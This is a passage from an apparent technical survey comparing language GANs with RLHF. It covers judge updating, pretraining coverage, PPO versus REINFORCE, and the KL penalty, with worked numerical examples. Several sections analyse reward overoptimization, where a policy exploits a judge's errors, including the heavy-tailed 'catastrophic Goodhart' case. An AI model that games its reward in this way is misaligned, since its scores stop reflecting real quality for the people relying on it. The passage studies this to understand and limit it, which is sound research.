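This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances simply add up. It also can't hold for a judge that changes at every step, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down for very short rounds. Still, it suggests that new comparisons reduce the damage from a judge that is wrong about unfamiliar answers, the part of the curve that β describes, but not the random errors associated with α.

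Gao and colleagues recommended periodic retraining on fresh human feedback where possible, citing 2022 work by Bai and colleagues. When training models to reason, however, developers now often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer, as Bou and colleagues describe. This program can stay frozen because a correct answer is still correct when the policy finds a new way to reach it. Other recent methods, such as PRIME and TANGO, keep updating a learned judge of the reasoning steps alongside the policy, but they also rely on labels for whether the final answer was right.

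### The moving target

Refreshing a reward model and co-training a discriminator both update the judge on the policy's latest answers, but only the discriminator's target changes with the policy. New human comparisons improve the reward model's estimate of preferences that already existed. A discriminator's ideal score for an answer is log(p/π), where p is the answer's probability in the real data and π is its probability under the policy. When π changes, the correct score changes too, so even a perfect discriminator would need updating.

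GAD has this problem because its discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. Ma and colleagues point out that if a mistake disappears from those answers for a few training steps, the discriminator stops learning about it, even though the student could easily make it again.

Their method, persistent-negative training, keeps a pool of recent comparisons between teacher and student answers. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The student itself still learns only from fresh answers. The discriminator's ideal score becomes

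log(p(y) / (0.5π(y) + 0.5h(y)))

where h(y) is the answer's share in the pool.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher writes one kind of answer, A, 80% of the time and another, B, 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. A discriminator trained only on the current student should score A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains equal numbers of A and B, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but one unusual batch of answers has less influence.

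The pool also makes the judge slower to respond to real changes. Suppose the student overshoots and writes A 95% of the time. A judge trained only on fresh answers should now score B 1.56 higher than A, which would push the student back. With the same evenly split pool, A is still ahead by 0.42, so the student would keep moving in the wrong direction until newer answers filled the pool. In the main setup, the pool held 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 training steps' worth, so old answers did not stay for long.

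When the discriminators used equal amounts of compute, persistent-negative training beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three graders and four sets of prompts. The average gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points, about as large as GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues trained each student three times with each method. They caution that the 24 results are not independent, because the prompts and reference answers are shared.

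The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator fell below 50% accuracy six times, meaning it gave the student's answer the higher score more often than not. With the pool, this happened once, and the lowest accuracy rose from 41% to 46%. Each discriminator faced a different student, so these figures reflect both networks and don't show that a steadier discriminator caused the better scores.

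RAL goes further and freezes its co-trained judge for short periods. In the abstract-writing experiments, it skipped updates to the judge while a running average of the judge's accuracy was above 75%, for up to 50 steps in a row. For the hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also added old answers to the judge's training data and computed rewards with a running average of the judge's past versions. Each update kept 99.5% of this average's previous value, so the average took about 140 updates to move halfway to a new judge. Training still fluctuated, but the policy repeatedly recovered.

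## How much did pretraining the generator contribute?

A policy gradient can only reinforce answers that the policy already sometimes produces. Pretraining on large amounts of general text makes good answers common enough for this to work, and RLHF probably could not have succeeded without it. But pretraining was not enough to make language GANs succeed. When researchers applied SeqGAN's method to GPT-2, training diverged, and the GANs that did work on pretrained models gained too little to replace likelihood training.

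### Why rare answers go unrewarded

Suppose only one answer to a prompt is good, and the judge gives it a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If the policy writes the good answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 64 samples and p = 0.05, the good answer appears about three times on average, and at least once in 96% of batches. With p = 10⁻⁶, it appears in about one batch in 15,600. In the other batches, every answer scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

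A small difference in the probability of each token can separate these two cases, because the probabilities multiply. If the policy gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. At 0.86 per token, the answer's probability is about 0.05. A generator that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would write a particular 20-token answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴.

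Drawing more samples only partly helps. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the answer's probability through p = σ(θ). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.0475 at p = 0.05 but only about 10⁻⁶ at p = 10⁻⁶, so even an exact policy gradient would be about 47,500 times weaker for the rarer answer. Likelihood training instead maximizes log p, whose slope is 1 − p. This slope is largest, close to 1, when the answer is rare, but likelihood training requires someone to supply the answer first.

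The problem is milder when the judge gives partial credit, because the policy can then improve from mediocre answers to good ones. ScratchGAN, whose discriminator scored every prefix, learned without likelihood pretraining.

Experiments on recent models match the calculation when rewards are all-or-nothing. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a target quotation to several versions of a model that differed in how likely they were to produce it at the start. The versions that gave it almost no probability, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, did not learn it at all.

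Theorists use "coverage" to mean the probability that a model gives to high-quality answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that efficient exploration requires a base model with good coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-n sampling also requires good coverage, but does not determine the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

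Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the common view that it mostly makes models succeed more often at problems they could already solve. Models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models when both get only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when both get many. Some of this may be luck, since a model with enough attempts will eventually guess the right answer to a problem with few possible answers. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), other researchers maintain that rewards for correct answers can extend what a base model can do.

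### What SeqGAN's pretraining lacked

SeqGAN and most of its successors began with likelihood training on tiny datasets. The standard image caption dataset has 10,000 training captions, or roughly 114,000 words. The news dataset has about 279,000 sentences and 7.5 million words. Developers now pretrain large language models on trillions of tokens.

A small network trained on one of these datasets could write passable captions or news sentences, but many of its samples were broken. The discriminator later used the same texts as its examples of human writing. Its feedback could help the generator match those texts more closely, but it added no new texts. In RLHF, people's comparisons add information that the pretraining text did not contain. Experiments in machine translation suggest that this difference matters.

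### Evidence from machine translation

Before RLHF, translation researchers often refined likelihood-trained models with policy gradients, using BLEU as the reward. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that this rarely improved strong systems, and that in one project, higher BLEU scores did not lead to better human ratings.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward caused even the gains that did appear. When they fine-tuned a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every sample, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

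A constant reward can change a model because each update depends on which token is sampled. Suppose a policy without a baseline chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling the more likely token raises its logit by 0.1 units, and sampling the other lowers it by 0.9 units. These effects cancel on average, but nine updates out of ten favor the more likely token, so a short training run will usually sharpen the distribution. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 when the translation system was trained with the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism might explain why Caccia and colleagues could match the gains from GAN training by lowering the temperature.

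Choshen and colleagues also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. The real model ranked the right token first in about two thirds of cases, but fourth or lower in about half of the rest. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only when the pretrained model was already nearly correct.

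In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with experiments that tested two situations separately. In one, the model had already learned from the dataset used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had learned from a different dataset and had to adapt to a new domain. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar data | New domain |
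|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-trained starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the new domain's reference translations | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training is a related method that weighs several sampled translations of the same sentence against one another; here it used five.

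On familiar data, no method gained more than 0.6 points, consistent with the small gains Choshen and colleagues had seen. In the new domain, the best method gained 6.7 points. The constant reward sharpened the model there more than the BLEU reward did but produced no improvement, so sharpening can't explain the gains. Results also differed on subtracting a baseline, which stopped Choshen and colleagues' system from learning but helped Kiegeland and Kreutzer's.

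SeqGAN resembles the familiar-data column, since its generator had already learned from the texts that defined the reward. RLHF is closer to the new-domain column, because the reward reflects preferences the model has not learned. In the last row, learning directly from good examples worked better than learning from scores of the model's own attempts, which shows why likelihood training was so hard to beat.

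Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed with Choshen and colleagues that the starting model matters. They noted that all their reinforcement learning methods would fail if training started from scratch, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a reward above zero.

The simulation's discouraging results about low-ranked tokens may not fully apply to RLHF, because the simulation had exactly one right token at each step. A request for a summary has many good answers, so a pretrained model is more likely to already rank at least one of them fairly high.

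### Did RLHF need PPO?

RLHF's success could be due to a better optimizer, since SeqGAN used plain REINFORCE and OpenAI's RLHF projects used PPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to Basics* by using simpler methods on pretrained models. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Llama to answer as helpful assistants. Within each setting, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same frozen reward model.

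One of the methods was REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. Another, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the first has an advantage of 0.4 because the other three average 0.5. The remaining advantages are 0, 0 and −0.4.

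GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

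PPO came last in all three settings. Its clipping affected less than 5% of the loss terms, and removing the clipping did no harm. PPO can also reduce the noise in its updates by introducing some bias, and the more it did this, the lower its reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute these results to the strong starting model. They point out that researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for text when they started from random or weak models. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the most likely token at each step after the first had a probability of about 60%. The top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary together had more than 90%, so the policy in effect chooses among a handful of sensible continuations.

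The largest gap in the table probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, because its Llama answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful answer. The gap for summaries is much smaller. The experiment had no poorly pretrained model for comparison, so it supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. It shows, however, that RLHF can work with nearly the same update that SeqGAN used, so PPO was not the decisive change.

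### Putting GANs on pretrained models

Around 2020, two groups, Wu, Li and Yu (*TextGAIL*, 2021) and Scialom and colleagues (ColdGANs), built language GANs on pretrained models. Their work is the closest historical test of the pretraining explanation. The ColdGANs project also produced the discriminator that misclassified a generator's most likely summaries as human writing. The table compares both groups' GANs with the RLHF summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues built at about the same time.

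| | TextGAIL | ColdGANs | RLHF summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | T5-small, 60 million; BART, 400 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Judge | RoBERTa, 125 million, comparing generated and human text | Same architecture and pretraining as the generator, scoring one text | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Judge during policy training | Co-trained | Co-trained, updated after each pass through the data | Frozen |
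| Optimizer | PPO | REINFORCE with cautious sampling | PPO |
| KL penalty | No | No | Yes |
| Tasks | Captions, news, sentences from three given words, story endings | News, question writing, summaries | Summaries |

In TextGAIL, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 by likelihood on part of each dataset. During adversarial training, they mixed human texts into the generator's batches, starting at 30% of each batch, and gave these texts a fixed positive reward. They note that this resembles adding some likelihood training to the GAN objective.

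They compared TextGAIL with a GPT-2 trained only by likelihood. For each task, five crowd workers judged each of 100 pairs of outputs:

| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Likelihood preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentences from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

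Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Both tasks gave the model an input to respond to, so the discriminator could compare its output with a human response to the same input. The margin for story endings is large, but the automatic scores improved less. BLEU on two-word sequences rose from 7.44 to 7.77 for story endings and from 15.74 to 16.21 for writing sentences from three words. The variety of word pairs also increased on both tasks, so the gains did not come from sharpening alone.

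Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the method on the three-word task:

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 | 16.23 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 | 15.14 |
| Discriminator sees one text at a time | 17.3 | 13.72 |
| Without PPO | 111.1 | Training diverged |
| Without human texts in the batches | 132.6 | Not reported |
| SeqGAN's method on pretrained models | 140.4 | Training diverged |

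The last row is the most direct evidence that a pretrained generator wasn't enough. The generator produced good samples at first, but policy gradient training still ruined it.

The discriminator needed pretraining too. When TextGAIL's discriminator was a RoBERTa that had not been pretrained, its BLEU score fell below that of ordinary likelihood training. Wu and colleagues also tested the discriminators on a task they had not been trained for, choosing the sensible ending of a story from two options. The pretrained discriminator was right 79.1% of the time and the other 51.2%, where guessing would give 50%. RLHF has the same advantage, since developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. Newer adversarial methods also use pretrained discriminators. VARL, described in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), builds its discriminator from the generator's own pretrained model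 and trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps.

PPO appears essential in TextGAIL but unnecessary in *Back to Basics*. One likely reason is that TextGAIL's discriminator kept changing, which Wu and colleagues blame for the noisy updates, while Ahmadian and colleagues' reward model stayed fixed. TextGAIL's updates were also noisier because each used only 8 or 16 texts, compared with at least 256 in *Back to Basics*.

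ColdGANs (Scialom et al.) kept REINFORCE but changed how the generator explores. Even a pretrained model occasionally samples a very unlikely token, and one such token can spoil a text. The paper cites an estimate that ordinary sampling picks at least one in more than 99.96% of 20-token sequences. ColdGANs therefore sampled mainly from the most likely tokens and at low temperatures.

Because this sampler draws some texts more often than the generator itself would, each text's update has to be reweighted by

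π(y) / q(y)

where π(y) is the text's probability under the generator and q(y) its probability under the cautious sampler. A text that the sampler draws ten times too often counts for one tenth as much. The average update stays correct, but the generator rarely has to learn from broken text. The reward was simply 1 if the discriminator classified the text as human and 0 otherwise. Scialom and colleagues found that such a sparse reward was sufficient as long as the generator started out well.

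| Model and training | Question writing (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| T5-small, GAN with ordinary sampling | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN | 20.55 | 40.61 |
| BART, likelihood | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, ColdGAN | 23.05 | 41.12 |

With ordinary sampling, GAN training made a pretrained T5 worse on both tasks. With cautious sampling, it made the model slightly better. With likelihood training alone, replacing T5-small with BART improved question writing by 3.0 points, while adversarial training added 0.9 points to T5-small and 0.4 to BART. On news sentences, the ColdGAN beat likelihood training along the whole quality-diversity curve, which Scialom and colleagues believed no earlier language GAN had done.

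Three people also rated the questions from the BART models on a scale of 1 to 5. Adversarial training raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36. Relevance hardly changed, from 4.43 to 4.45, and answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01.

### What the pretrained GANs still lacked

Pretraining made adversarial training workable when combined with other stabilizing methods. In the later GAD experiments, a student model did worse if it skipped its warm-up, which also suggests that a good starting point matters. But TextGAIL took about 4.5 times as long to train as the likelihood baseline, which is a lot of extra training for gains that were clear on only two of its four tasks.

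The RLHF summarizer differed from both GANs in its labels, its frozen judge, its KL penalty and its size, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these produced its larger gains. PPO's clipping limited how far TextGAIL's generator could move in one update, but TextGAIL's objective had no term that measured how far the generator had moved in total. The human texts in its batches may have partly made up for this.

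RLHF also had more new information to give its policy than adversarial training did. The discriminators in TextGAIL and ColdGANs learned from human examples, which the likelihood baseline could use directly, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' supervised baseline was not trained on the labelers' comparisons.

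## What does the KL penalty do?

RLHF's KL penalty, which TextGAIL and ColdGANs lacked, discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. It can keep the policy from exploiting a judge's mistakes, but only if its weight is high enough for the size of those mistakes. In OpenAI's experiments it worked much like stopping training early, and several recent methods succeed with a tiny penalty or none, so the penalty is probably not the main reason RLHF succeeded.

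### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, RLHF maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

where π is the policy, ρ the reference model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so we can write the objective as a single average:

J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log ρ(y) − r(y)/β]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

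where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The logarithm of π*(y) is log ρ(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. Cai and colleagues prove this as the first step in deriving RARO.

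The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25.

### How the protection depends on β

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a good answer 29% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time. The judge gives these rewards of 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1, so it badly overrates the nonsense. The table shows the best policy at several penalty weights.

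| β | Plain | Good | Nonsense | Judge's average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | −0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | −0.98 |

At β = 1, the three weights before rescaling are 0.70, 0.29 × e = 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. The good answer becomes the most common, and the nonsense is limited to 12% although it has the highest reward. At β = 0.25, the weight of the nonsense is multiplied by e¹², or about 163,000, and it makes up nearly all of the answers. The judge's average reward rises with each row of the table, while the true value rises a little and then collapses. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

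The protection also depends on how rare the nonsense was in the reference model. If the reference model wrote it only once in a billion answers, its share at β = 0.25 would be about one in 100,000 instead of 99%. Good pretraining therefore makes the penalty more effective, because a well-pretrained reference model gives broken text an extremely low probability. The penalty does much less against a fault that the reference model already shows often. A policy that always gives the same answer incurs a penalty of only 1.2β if the reference model gave that answer 29% of the time, compared with 20.7β if it gave it once in a billion. If a judge overrates long-winded answers and the reference model is often long-winded, the penalty will do little to stop the policy from becoming more so.

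### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result. Here the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) measures the fit. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian updates.

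This view separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, developers might want a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before. The target is the reference model with the probability of every text containing a swear word set to zero and the rest rescaled. Developers could train a policy toward this target, or sample from the reference model and discard texts that contain swear words.

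Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, as a language GAN's generator would against a fixed discriminator. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither a better reward nor better exploration would change this. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would be highest for one text, or for a few tied ones.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes the divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Its evidence is that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty makes text degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's.

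That argument shows where unpenalized training would end if it ran forever, but actual training stops long before that. A policy can improve a great deal before it reaches a bad optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The theory also doesn't explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

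### Does the penalty improve the answers?

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by varying its weight, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably change the gold score, which stood in for true quality. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so the effect on quality was like stopping an unpenalized run early.

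The formula for π* predicts the higher proxy score. Of all the policies at the same distance from the reference model, π* has the highest average reward from the judge. But the formula measures quality only by the judge's reward, so a mistake that the judge rewards raises a response's probability as much as a real improvement with the same reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in the rest of their experiments.

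Early stopping is still valuable when quality peaks and then falls. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled it. A penalty can hold the policy at some distance, but someone still has to choose that distance. Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to stay near it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence, but gives another reason to use them: developers usually want a model that behaves somewhat differently, not one that pursues a reward without limit.

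Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without the penalty were still somewhat constrained, because PPO limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift from the starting point. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

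Methods like DPO provide a further test, because they have the penalty built in. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z

When we compare two answers to the same prompt, log Z cancels, so DPO can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/ρ) and train the policy directly on preferences. Policies trained this way still overoptimized, and in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

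### When the judge makes extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a very small KL divergence doesn't protect against some kinds of reward error. The paper treats the judge's reward as true value plus error and considers how often the error is extreme on the reference model's answers. The error is "heavy-tailed" if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and "light-tailed" otherwise.

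For example, suppose rewards are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises their frequency to one in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains more than one point of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.013, because it matches the reference model 99.9% of the time. If it instead produces rewards above a million in one of every million answers, it gains just as much, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003.

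If the reward is light-tailed, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same two changes each still gain about one point, but each now has a divergence of about 1. Extreme answers are so rare under the reference model that the policy must diverge further from it to gain that point.

If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its answers are on average no better than that model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without bound.

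They then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The larger model's rewards for the Llama texts and the smaller model's rewards for random tokens were both close to a bell curve, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

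An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found little to exploit. A policy that wrote the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out higher-scoring ones.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent of quality. A feature of an answer, such as the nonsense in the worked example, can raise the judge's score while making the answer worse. The KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, and it may also fail when they are tied to low quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success.

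But extreme rewards can't explain why language GANs failed. SeqGAN's discriminator gave scores between 0 and 1, and catastrophic Goodhart can't occur when the reward is bounded.

### How language GANs stayed close to human text

Some language GANs alternated adversarial updates with likelihood updates on human text, a technique that Caccia and colleagues credit to the LeakGAN paper. TextGAIL similarly mixed human texts into its batches. These methods use human text to constrain the generator, whereas the KL penalty uses a reference model.

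The two anchors discourage different mistakes. Likelihood training averages over human text, so it penalizes the generator for leaving things out. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own text, so it penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model wouldn't. Suppose that human text contains the plain answer, the good answer and the nonsense in the same shares as the reference model, and consider two ways the policy might change:

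| Change in the policy | Increase in likelihood loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer falls from 29% to 0.1%, replaced by the plain answer | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| Nonsense rises from 1% to 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The likelihood loss and the KL divergence differ more when the nonsense is rarer. If people never write it, a generator that produces it 30% of the time has only 70% of its probability left for human text, which adds −log 0.7, or 0.36, to the likelihood loss. The loss is the same whether the other 30% is slightly odd or gibberish. For the same generator, the KL divergence is 5.6 if the reference model gives the nonsense a probability of one in a billion.

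Anchoring the policy to data requires human-written text, but anchoring it to a reference model does not, because the reference model can assign a probability to any answer the policy writes. This let InstructGPT train on prompts without human-written answers. Its main version used both anchors, adding the likelihood of pretraining text to the KL-penalized reward.

Anchoring language GANs to the data did not fix them. Caccia and colleagues tried alternating adversarial updates with likelihood updates, among other options, and plain likelihood training still performed better.

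### Would a KL penalty have helped a language GAN?

A KL penalty suits a frozen discriminator but conflicts with the goal of a co-trained one. Suppose the discriminator is perfect and its reward is the logit, log(p/π), where p is the reference text's distribution. If the discriminator is frozen at the start, when the policy still equals the reference model ρ, the best policy is proportional to

ρ(y) · (p(y) / ρ(y))^(1/β)

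If the discriminator keeps up with the policy, training can settle only at a compromise between the human or teacher text and the starting model, proportional to

p(y)^(1/(1+β)) · ρ(y)^(β/(1+β))

In the earlier discriminator example, answers A, B and C made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the reference text, while the policy initially gave them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The table shows where the policy would end up.

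| β | Frozen discriminator (A, B, C) | Co-trained discriminator (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 34%, 32%, 34% |
| 0.25 | 96%, 4%, 0.2% | 44%, 31%, 25% |
| 0.001 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 30%, 20% |

To match the reference text, the policy needs a penalty weight of 1 if the discriminator is frozen, but a weight close to zero if the discriminator is co-trained, because a strong penalty keeps the policy too close to its starting model. SeqGAN's starting model often wrote broken sentences, so a strong penalty would have preserved some of the faults that adversarial training was supposed to remove. This calculation leaves out noise and imperfect discriminators, which might make some penalty worthwhile.

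Recent adversarial methods use very weak KL penalties. Cai and colleagues gave RARO's penalty a weight of 0.001, the same as Chi and colleagues used for GAD. At this weight, the penalty is about 0.007 for an answer that the policy is a thousand times as likely to give as the reference model. GAD rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty has little effect unless the policy moves very far from the reference model.

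The version of GAD with a frozen discriminator apparently failed with the same KL penalty weight, so GAD's stability came mainly from updating the discriminator. Chi and colleagues did not report whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the failure.

### Training without a penalty

Some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a method for training a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary in this setting because a model has to change a lot to learn to write long chains of reasoning, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far.

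The formula for π* suggests another reason. A weak penalty amplifies whatever the judge rewards, which is safe as long as the judge rewards only correct answers. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, the best policy solves it 28% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25. In the worked example, the same change in β raised the share of nonsense to 99%.

Trained without the KL penalty, DAPO's model went from nearly 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition. The team's first attempt with standard GRPO reached 30%. The team added its techniques one at a time to measure their effects but didn't separately test removing the penalty, so the result shows that training can work without it, but not that removing it helped.

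The checker grades only the final answer, so DAPO needed other ways to control the rest of the text. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, so DAPO changed how the loss weights long answers and subtracted reward from those longer than 16,384 tokens. It also kept a version of PPO's clipping, which limits each update but not the total distance. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) studies this kind of limit on each update. Its method, DRPO, adjusts the limit to the size of each advantage. In all six experiments, DRPO beat a plain KL penalty toward the policy that had generated the samples. Neither DAPO nor DRPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model.

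*UloRL* (2025), another method for training models on very long answers, followed DAPO in removing the penalty. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes two methods that kept a KL penalty, REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's method. Cai and colleagues also kept their penalty weight at 0.001 when they trained with a verifier for comparison.

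Removing the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model. The gold scores of Gao and colleagues' unpenalized policies rose and then fell. RLHF can therefore start to work without a penalty, but someone then has to stop training in time or update the reward model.

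## Were language GANs simply too small?

Language GANs were tiny by today's standards, which probably hurt them. In 2026 experiments that paired modern language models with a co-trained judge, larger judges gave better results, and the largest matched a program that checks answers. But size can't explain everything, because RLHF already worked in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter model, about twice the size of a 2020 language GAN that barely improved on likelihood training.

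### The case for scale

Language GANs may have failed because nobody trained one large enough to work. Image GANs offer some support for this explanation, since many researchers lost interest in them too, even though BigGAN, a large image generator from 2018, had performed well when trained on 300 million images. Later image GANs also worked at large scale.

Small size should have hurt likelihood training too, yet likelihood training still did better when Caccia and colleagues gave both methods the same generator code. Size can explain the failure of language GANs only if adversarial training gains more from scale than likelihood training does. This is plausible, because a language GAN needs a capable discriminator and enough samples to average out the noise of the policy gradient, while likelihood training needs neither.

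The comparison with images is only suggestive, because an image generator receives a gradient for every pixel, whereas a language GAN trained by policy gradient receives just a few numbers for each text.

### How small were they?

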